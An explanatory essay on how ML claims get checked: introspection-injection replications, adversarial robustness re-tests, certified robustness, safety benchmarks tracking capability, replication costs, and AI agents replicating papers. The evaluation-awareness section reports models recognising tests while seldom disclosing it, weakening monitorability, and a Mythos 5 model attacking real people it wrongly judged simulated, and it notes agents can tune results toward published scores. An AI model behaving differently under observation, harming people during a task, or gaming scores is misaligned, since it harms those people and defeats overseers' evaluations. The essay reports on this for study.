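In steering, researchers alter a model's activations to change what it writes. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used the same method to test whether a model can report on its internal activity. He computed a direction for a concept, such as love or text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations at a chosen layer. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

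An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept, both before the model had written anything that could give the concept away. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse, and models that had received only the initial training on text did not succeed. Lindsey concluded that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is important for the ability. If models could do this reliably, developers could ask them about hidden goals or errors instead of decoding their activations.

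In 2026 an independent researcher tried to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta that was also post-trained. The researcher used two of Lindsey's concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt, and ran 20 trials of each combination. None of the 400 trials met all four conditions. The model also never reported an injected thought in 80 trials without one, so it was not answering yes every time. The researcher also tested other layers and a finer range of strengths, with no successes.

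With a weak injection, Llama wrote coherently but did not mention the concept, while with a strong one it named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as long strings of the word "caps". Lindsey had found a range in between where Opus could name the concept and stay coherent, but the researcher testing Llama found no such range.

The 400 trials are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of them used strengths that might not have worked on any model. There were 80 trials at each strength. If only one strength was suitable, zero successes in its 80 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. That rules out a rate anywhere near 20% for these two concepts under the conditions tested, but not a rare ability or one that appears with other concepts.

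The researcher tentatively suggests that the ability depends on Anthropic's particular post-training, probably combined with the size of its largest models. There are other possible explanations. The researcher stored Llama's parameters at reduced precision to save memory, which may have disturbed the activations, and the code that added the directions may have differed from Anthropic's.

Other experiments on open models have reproduced part of Lindsey's result. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models can detect something unusual without being able to identify the concept. Another group used a more sensitive measure, the change in the probability of answering yes, and found signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and, in a single run, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The signal was strong in late layers but dropped sharply before the output. A critic has warned that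 these shifts may reflect a general tendency to say yes.

Macar and colleagues identified features that carry evidence of an injection and others that keep this evidence from reaching the answer. When they suppressed the second kind, the model detected injections more often. Llama 405B might therefore have registered the injections without reporting them, but nobody seems to have tested this. So far, the evidence from open models supports some ability to detect an injection, but not the ability Lindsey reported to both detect and correctly name it.

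### When only the developer can run the experiment

The Llama result cannot refute Lindsey's finding about Claude. To repeat his experiment on Opus, a researcher would need to change the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic keeps the parameters private and lets customers send and receive text, so outsiders can test how well Claude answers questions but cannot inject a concept into its activations or train their own SAEs on it.

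Outsiders can only try the experiment on another model. If it fails there, the original finding may be wrong, or the models may differ in a way that matters. Anthropic does not disclose how large Opus is, so nobody outside the company can say whether Llama 405B is a fair substitute. The details of post-training matter even more, because they are the leading explanation for the difference. A success on an open model would be easier to interpret, since it would show that the effect does not depend on anything specific to Anthropic.

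Private data can cause the same problem. An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage and suspected that the dataset might be one of the rare exceptions, or that the baseline had been too weak. They showed that the type of baseline Anthropic used performs poorly, but they could not check whether the dataset was an exception without access to it.

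A company can allow a real check without publishing its model. Anthropic could let outside researchers choose new concepts, write down the scoring rules in advance, and run the injections on Opus under supervision. It could also apply its own post-training to an open model and see whether the effect appears, which would test the explanation the Llama researcher favors.

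## Claims that a model is safe or robust by construction

Some developers claim that their model will resist certain kinds of failure even when someone tries to cause them. Such a claim covers every possible input, so testing some of them cannot prove it. The longest record of these claims being tested comes from image classifiers, because researchers have been publishing and breaking defenses for them for more than a decade.

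### Small changes to a picture

An image classifier takes in pixel values and picks a category, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it pick the wrong one by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. In the most common test, the attacker may change each value in a small photo from the CIFAR-10 dataset by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. A classifier f gets credit for an image x with the correct label y only if

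f(x + δ) = y for every change δ within that limit.

The share of test images that meet this condition is the robust accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered images is called clean accuracy.

Researchers cannot test a large network on every possible change to an image. Instead, they run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the network misclassify the image, and count the images for which it finds none. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better search might have succeeded on more images. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look stronger than it is, much as a poorly tuned baseline makes a new architecture look better than it is.

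### Forty-eight of 49 scores fell

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into one automatic test and applied it to defenses from recent conferences. They used the same settings for every defense, except that they slightly modified the test for classifiers that include a random step.

| | Ordinary classifiers | Classifiers with a random step |
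|---|---|---|
| Published results tested | 49 | 9 |
| Lower than published | 48 | 9 |
| Lower by more than 10 points | 13 | 7 |
| Lower by more than 30 points | 8 | 2 |

The one exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its inventors had obtained with an attack that required far more computation. Among the ordinary classifiers, the median drop was about 4 points, so most of these defenses worked, but somewhat less well than reported.

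The most impressive claims did worst. Of the four highest published scores on the main CIFAR-10 test, three fell by more than 20 points. The highest dropped from 68.7% to 36.5%. All three ended up below a 2018 model that used adversarial training (training on attacked images), whose score fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

These failures are more conclusive than those in the re-tests of Transformer modifications, where a new architecture may have scored badly because the testers chose unsuitable settings. A successful attack produces an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone with the model can confirm the error. Poor settings could only have weakened the attack, making the defense look better. The main remaining doubt concerns models that Croce and Hein had to retrain from released code because the originals were unavailable.

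The revised scores are still upper limits. One defense's published score of 52.4% fell to 18.5% in the automatic test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) later lowered it to 7.4% just by running one of the attacks more times.

### The leaderboard since then

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this automatic test. Its organizers run the test themselves instead of accepting the inventors' scores, and they lower a score if anyone finds a stronger attack. Inventors normally have to share their trained parameters. The organizers also exclude several types of defense that tend to defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. These exclusions make the scores more reliable, but the leaderboard cannot show whether an excluded design works.

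The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 test was 66.6% in 2021. By July 2026 it was 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyzed 186 models from four of the leaderboard's tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, possibly because it used an older version of the leaderboard. Even the best model in *VanillaBench* fails on about a quarter of the images when attacked, and none of the 98 models the paper lists for this test is newer than 2024.

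In 2021 the leading entries all used improved forms of adversarial training, and the models available for download were all variants of the residual network, an ordinary architecture. So the robustness that survived re-testing came mainly from how researchers trained the networks, not from a new design.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 points on the main CIFAR-10 test. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when he counted only pairs with the same architecture. The model with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes almost 13 times as many errors on them. Part of that difference comes from architecture and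 training data rather than robustness.

### A guarantee that no attack can break

A proof gives a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. The most robust model Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The inventors' own attack had overstated its robustness, giving a published score of 96.38% that Croce and Hein's attacks lowered to 93.96%. The proven limit held, and the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%.

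Proofs of this kind had worked only for fairly small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a guarantee that applies to a classifier of any size. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, asks the classifier for a category each time, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most likely category has probability p_A, and no other category has a probability above p_B. Then no change to the image shorter than

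R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the distribution below it. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because the noisy versions of two similar images overlap heavily, and the classifier must give a noisy image the same answer whichever original it came from. With only two categories, a change of length ℓ leaves the leading one with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ℓ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the normal distribution below z. In the example, a change of length 0.32 lowers the probability from 90% to 74% at worst. A change of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, and a longer one might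 make the other category win.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's architecture or training, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it, and only a mistake in the proof or the program could. A small uncertainty remains because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large. The estimate took 110 seconds for a photo from the ImageNet collection.

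The guarantee is also narrow. A change of length 0.64 could alter a single pixel value by 163 brightness levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet input, it would alter each by less than half a level. The attacks in the main CIFAR-10 test may change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, for a length of up to 1.74, so a certificate for 0.64 would not cover them. It also doesn't cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture or photographing the object from another side. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

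Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. On ImageNet, it falls quickly as the radius grows.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### When a better model looks safer

No comparable proof exists for broad properties such as honesty, partly because nobody can define them as precisely as a change in pixel values. Developers of language models rely on safety benchmarks instead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability.

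They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests into a single number for each model, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then measured how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed this capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

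| Measure | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Whether a model's stated confidence matches its results | 0.96 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's stated confidence matches its results | 0.20 |
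| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues applied 15 measures of values and truthfulness to chat models, and nine had a correlation above 0.6 with general capability. Capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so most of these nine could be mistaken for capability tests. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

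Whether one model appears better calibrated than another can depend on which of the table's two confidence measures is used. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The first model scores 0.05 and the second 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

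A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model needs knowledge to avoid misconceptions, so a more capable one may really be more truthful. But to credit a safety method with the improvement, developers would have to compare models of equal capability, just as a matched comparison of architectures requires equal compute. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

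*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents and found that, among models from the same company, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It averaged −0.14 for a measure of misalignment and 0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. Models with similar capability often had different safety scores on these tests, so capability alone does not explain the safety scores.

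*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models similarly, but benchmarks with the same safety label did not. A model might therefore rank as the safest on one benchmark and average on another with the same label. The study does not treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept such as fairness may have several parts, and a model that does well on one may do poorly on another.

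Capability can also make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which evaluators may judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

Safety claims are harder to check than accuracy claims. A second team can remeasure average accuracy on the same fixed set of questions, but a safety claim covers rare failures on inputs that are not in any test. If a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a harmful answer, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that limit, a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers.

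Attackers also choose their requests deliberately. Safeguards on language models have held up about as poorly as the early image defenses. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, although protection was improving.

Language models pose a further problem because, unlike image classifiers, they may recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time.

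Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of situations, but never when it identifies the situation as a test. If it identifies 80% of test cases as tests and never mistakes real use for a test, testers will observe harm in only 1% of cases, a fifth of the rate in real use. Running more test cases would give the same misleading figure.

The 80% figure alone does not show that Opus 4.6 behaves this way, because a model can recognize a test and still act the same. For its newer models, Anthropic reports a more direct measure, the share of transcripts in which the model's internal activity appears to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. That share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how those choices changed,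 so readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

Testers cannot rely on a model to disclose that it suspects it is being evaluated. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed in only 2.3% of interactions that it knew it was being evaluated. Its predecessor identified evaluations slightly less often, 72% of the time, but disclosed this in 11% of interactions. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

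A model can also wrongly believe it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

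A model that suspects it is being tested could become more careful or more reckless. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model believed the situation wasn't real. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of alignment, unless evaluators can show that it would have behaved the same way without that suspicion.

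## Who does the checking, and what it costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays people to test other organizations' models, but few people have a similar job testing architecture claims. Most of the checks described so far came from people with other goals, such as engineers choosing a design for their company's next model, researchers promoting their own method, or individuals working without pay. What they could test depended on their computing budget and on what the inventors had released.

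### What each checker can see

| Checker | Access | Reason to check | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Large computing budgets, private data and code | Deciding whether to adopt a design | Designs that don't fit their existing systems |
| University researchers | Public code and models, modest budgets | Publications | Effects that appear only at large scale |
| Benchmark organizations | Hidden test questions | Keeping their scores credible | Abilities outside the benchmark |
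| Open-model projects | Large training runs with public records | Building a better open model | Ideas that won't help the next model |
| Hired evaluators | Private models, on the client's terms | Fees | Questions the client doesn't ask |
| Government institutes | Some models before release | Public safety | Which part of a design produced a result |
| Unpaid individuals | Open models, a laptop or rented chips | Curiosity and reputation | Large models and long runs |

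Companies are the best equipped to check architecture claims, and they have a strong reason to get the answer right before spending millions of dollars on a training run. DeepSeek discovered the instability in hyper-connections by trying them in a 27-billion-parameter model. But a company can act on an internal test without publishing it, and publishing would help its competitors.

Academics are freer to publish negative results, though they usually need a new method for their next paper. Wen and colleagues audited optimizers and then proposed an improvement of their own. Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections in a paper that promotes a simpler one. Both comparisons are useful, but in each case the researchers had reason to hope that the existing method would perform worse.

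ARC Prize has hidden puzzles that outside developers cannot train on. It verifies selected custom-built systems if they are open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. It chose the Hierarchical Reasoning Model because the approach was popular and new. Running it on the two hidden puzzle sets cost $148.50 and $201. The second run took 12 hours and 35 minutes, but ARC Prize accepted it because testing ten optional saved versions of the model had added about 50 minutes.

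The experiments on the model's components went beyond this routine check. Konstantin Schürholt led them at Ndea, an AI company started by ARC Prize's founders. Ndea works on a rival approach that solves such puzzles by writing explicit programs. This could have biased the experiments, but ARC Prize published its code, and Ge and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy with a different experiment.

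Open-model projects make checking cheaper for everyone else. The nonprofit Ai2 released the data, recipes and intermediate versions of its OLMo 3 models, so other researchers can start from a serious baseline. Researchers from Ai2 and elsewhere also tested architectures directly in OlmPool, a 2026 project that Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe in *ArchSpace* (2026). The OlmPool researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters and found that a design's scores on short texts poorly predicted how well it would handle long ones. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, plans and tracks its experiments in public, including those that fail. David Hall, who helps run Marin, co-wrote the 2025 optimizer audit.

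Hired evaluators and government institutes can examine code and models that the public cannot. Appen reviewed Subquadratic's private code for its speed test, and AISI tests some models before release. Neither arrangement is meant to test whether a new architecture caused a model's performance, which would require training a second model without that architecture.

Individuals are most successful at checking claims about small models or published parameters. Veldanda needed only a laptop to show that the shape of the baseline determined the result. Memory limits were one reason to doubt the failed introspection experiment on Llama 405B.

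### Four hundred thousand dollars for one comparison

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 40,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and costs roughly $100,000, or about $2.50 per chip-hour, according to *Physics of Language Models*. Allen-Zhu trained each design of this size at two learning rates, so comparing the Transformer with and without Canon layers took four runs and about $400,000. Training each of the four configurations with three random seeds would have cost about $1.2 million.

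He trained 64 models: 16 with 8 billion parameters, 22 with 3 billion and 26 with 1.3 billion. If the cost is proportional to parameters times tokens, the whole study cost about $2.9 million, excluding the wider search for learning rates that came first. Meta's laboratory provided the computing. A university group with a few dozen chips could not have done the work in a reasonable time, because one 8-billion-parameter run would take 32 such chips more than seven weeks.

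Allen-Zhu argues for wider use of the small artificial tasks that first revealed Canon's benefit. Each run uses a model with at most 100 million parameters and costs a hundred to a thousand times less than ordinary pretraining. However, an inventor may choose to test the skills a new design handles well, so these tests are more convincing when the person who writes them has no design to promote.

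### Why failed ideas stay private

Wang and colleagues write that reports from companies such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi rarely document which ideas succeeded, which the developers abandoned, and why. 机器之心's *告别「小道消息」与研发黑盒！上海AI实验室探索「全开放预训练」开源模式* (2026), an announcement on a Chinese AI news site, says that such knowledge increasingly spreads through private conversations and rumor. MiniMax is a partial exception. It explained why it returned to full attention but gave no figures for the linear-time version.

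A company has little to gain from publishing a failure. Competitors who don't know about it may waste money on the same idea, and writing up a careful negative result takes engineers away from the next model. Outsiders therefore see only the ideas that worked or seemed to work, so they cannot correct for the winner's curse.

Academic researchers have a few more places to publish checks. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018, when volunteers, many of them students, tried to reproduce papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Its reports now go through the journal TMLR, whose reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and do not require a novel method. Publication rewards careful replication but does not fund it, and few students can train a model with billions of parameters.

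In *Position* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They included a sample submission criticizing a paper chosen for oral presentation at ICLR 2025. A conference paper counts for much more in a researcher's career than a blog post, so such a track could make it worthwhile to spend months checking someone else's result. The track would also need to accept successful replications, since researchers rewarded only for refutations would have the opposite bias from inventors. It is unclear whether any leading conference has acted on the proposal.

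### ArchSpace and its five budgets

ArchSpace, a public platform led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is an attempt to make architecture tests cheaper and more open. Its developers surveyed 2,919 papers on language-model architectures published between November 2023 and October 2026. Academic papers made up about a third of the total but received less than 10% of the citations, so non-academic papers averaged more than four times as many citations each.

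Wang and colleagues call the other group industry, but it includes any paper with at least one author at a company, government body, nonprofit or independent institute, so the ArchSpace paper would count as industry. Citations also reflect how many people use a model, not just whether its design is good. The survey is therefore evidence that academic proposals get less attention, but not that the field overlooks better designs.

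ArchSpace tests a proposal in two phases. Phase I compares it with a baseline at compute budgets of 10^18, 3 × 10^18, 10^19, 3 × 10^19 and 10^20 operations. Testing several budgets shows whether the ranking changes with scale. A proposal counts as an improvement if its fitted curve gives the lowest loss for the compute used.

Each budget allows a choice between a larger model and more data. With 10^20 operations, for example, a researcher can train a model with about 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one half that size on 20 billion. To find the best combination, ArchSpace fits

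L(M, D) = ε + (a/M^μ + b/D^δ)^γ,

where M is the number of operations per token, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. If γ is 1, this has the same form as the loss formula given earlier. The fitted values were 0.51 and 0.40, which means that a larger model and more data reinforce each other. This version matched the best measured losses to within 0.13% on average, compared with about 0.5% or 0.6% when γ was fixed at 1.

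Researchers can tune at three levels. At the cheapest, they train one model per budget with the baseline's settings. At the next, they try four to six model sizes per budget. At the most thorough, they also search over learning rates and batch sizes, for example with 16 combinations per model. The table gives rough costs, based on the price per operation of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter run. Small models often use chips less efficiently, so their real costs would probably be somewhat higher.

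| Test | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, one model per budget | 1.4 × 10^20 | $300 |
| Phase I, four to six sizes | 6–9 × 10^20 | $1,200–1,800 |
| Phase I, with 16 combinations of settings | 0.9–1.4 × 10^22 | $19,000–29,000 |
| Phase II, one run with settings already chosen | 1.5 × 10^21 | $3,100 |
| Phase II, full search for settings | 1.6 × 10^22 | $33,000 |
| One 8-billion-parameter run on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | $100,000 |

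Almost any research group can afford the $300 option as a first test, but it has the same weakness as the mass re-tests, because settings tuned for the baseline may not suit the new design. It also fits a curve with three constants to only five measurements, so one unlucky run could noticeably change the result. Removing the tuning problem costs 64 to 96 times as much.

Wang and colleagues checked their method on two baselines that use full attention in one of every four layers. The other layers use Gated DeltaNet in the Qwen3.5 baseline and sliding-window attention in the OLMo3 baseline. The fitted formulas predicted the losses of larger runs to within 0.5%, at budgets up to about ten times the largest used for fitting.

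The formula predicted losses that were 0.2% to 0.3% too high for Qwen3.5 and 0.3% to 0.5% too low for OLMo3. These errors are small when predicting one model's loss, but they matter more in a comparison, where they would misjudge the gap between the two designs by 0.5% to 0.8%. DeepSeek's form of hyper-connections lowered loss by about 1.1% in tests by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, so errors of this size could hide much of a useful gain.

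### Longer training and a public record

Phase II trains a 1-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, to check whether the advantage lasts through longer training. It also measures downstream performance, including retrieval from long texts, which loss alone can miss.

Training settings still strongly affect results. The Phase I formula gave a learning rate of about 0.0008 for the longer Qwen3.5 run, but the best measured rate was 0.003. Across 11 runs of the same architecture that differed only in learning rate and batch size, final losses varied by 1%, nearly as much as the gain from hyper-connections. Before the learning rate fell at the end of training, the run that finished best ranked eighth and the run that finished worst ranked first. Wang and colleagues therefore require researchers to compare finished runs.

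Phase II's small size also limits what its scores can show. After the first 150 billion tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 27% and 29% on the two groups of multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The scores rose to 51% and 59% after the second stage. Allen-Zhu had been unable to detect most differences between designs at a similar scale. The description of the two phases sets no minimum number of seeds, so a small lead in Phase II would be weak evidence.

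Contributors to ArchSpace first describe their idea and test plan in a public proposal. They then submit their code, training logs, trained parameters and results, along with failed trials and the settings they searched. Reviewers check whether the code matches the proposal and whether the experiments support the conclusion. ArchSpace also intends to share negative results. If contributors follow the rules, readers will be able to count how many attempts preceded a success.

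Contributors evaluate their own designs under the November framework, so the record does not make the tests independent. The July launch announcement described a more ambitious plan, in which ArchSpace itself would test approved proposals in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest tests would follow OLMo 3's full training process on about 6.2 trillion tokens. One such run at 8 billion parameters would cost about $620,000.

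Nobody outside the project seems to have completed the process yet. In July more than ten proposals were waiting for tests, but the November paper reports results only for the two baselines. One of the waiting proposals, Next Concept Prediction, comes from a paper led by Yuliang Liu, whose name is also on the ArchSpace paper. The platform will be a stronger check once outsiders use it and its reviewers have rejected an idea, or recorded it as a failure, when someone close to the project wanted it to succeed.

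### What AI agents can take over

Much of the cost of a small replication is labor. Somebody has to understand the paper, rewrite missing code and find out why the results differ from the published ones. In 2025 OpenAI introduced PaperBench, a test in which AI agents had to replicate 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference without using the authors' code. Giulio Starace and colleagues divided the work into 8,316 requirements, using grading schemes that the papers' authors had helped write. The best agent in the main comparison earned 21% of the available credit. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs earned 41% in 48 hours of work, while the best model earned 27%.

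Agents have since reproduced many more papers. In the RECLAIM study, the best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers with the fullest releases. This figure cannot be compared directly with PaperBench's, because agents in RECLAIM had to reproduce one result per paper and could use any released code. The public drive around ICML 2026 covered about 2,200 papers, far more than volunteers could have checked without agents.

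OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

A replication usually combines several tasks of this length. If a project has five and an agent has an independent 46% chance on each, it will finish all five without help only about 2% of the time. On average, a researcher would have to step in on two or three of them. The agent could still save days of work, and the success rate per task doubled in seven months.

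Replication is therefore becoming cheap first for small models and papers with released code. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $12,000 in a five-day week. Added to a $300 Phase I test, AI use at that rate would be most of the total cost, so a fall in that spending would matter a great deal. For a $400,000 comparison at 8 billion parameters, even free labor would save very little. Agents could reduce that bill only indirectly, by catching mistakes before the expensive runs or finding small tests that better predict the results of large ones.

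### Checking the agents

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence that the result is wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are sound, and an agent reproduces half of the sound claims and none of the others. It will succeed 40 times, close to RECLAIM's best rate, and fail 60 times, but 40 of those failures will be on sound claims. A failure therefore raises the chance that a claim is wrong only from 20% to 33%, which is a reason to look more closely but not to announce a refutation.

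Successful replications need checking too. An agent that knows the published score may keep changing the settings until its own score is close, and repeat the inventors' mistake. Hiding the published score until the agent has submitted its own would prevent this. An agent can also run a comparison that only looks fair. In the project by Yang and colleagues, for example, two models shared a seed but did not start with the same parameters.

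The grader is often also a model. PaperBench used one because human experts would have taken too long to grade every attempt. The automated judge in the drive around ICML made some mistakes. Two models may agree because they share a misunderstanding, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two independent people.

One remedy is to give agents some claims whose outcomes are already known, including a few false ones, without telling the agents which claims those are. The share of these they judge correctly shows how far to trust them on the rest. ArchSpace's baselines could do this for architecture tests. An agent that cannot come close to the published loss of 2.488 for the 1-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 baseline, given the same data and settings, is not ready to judge a new design.
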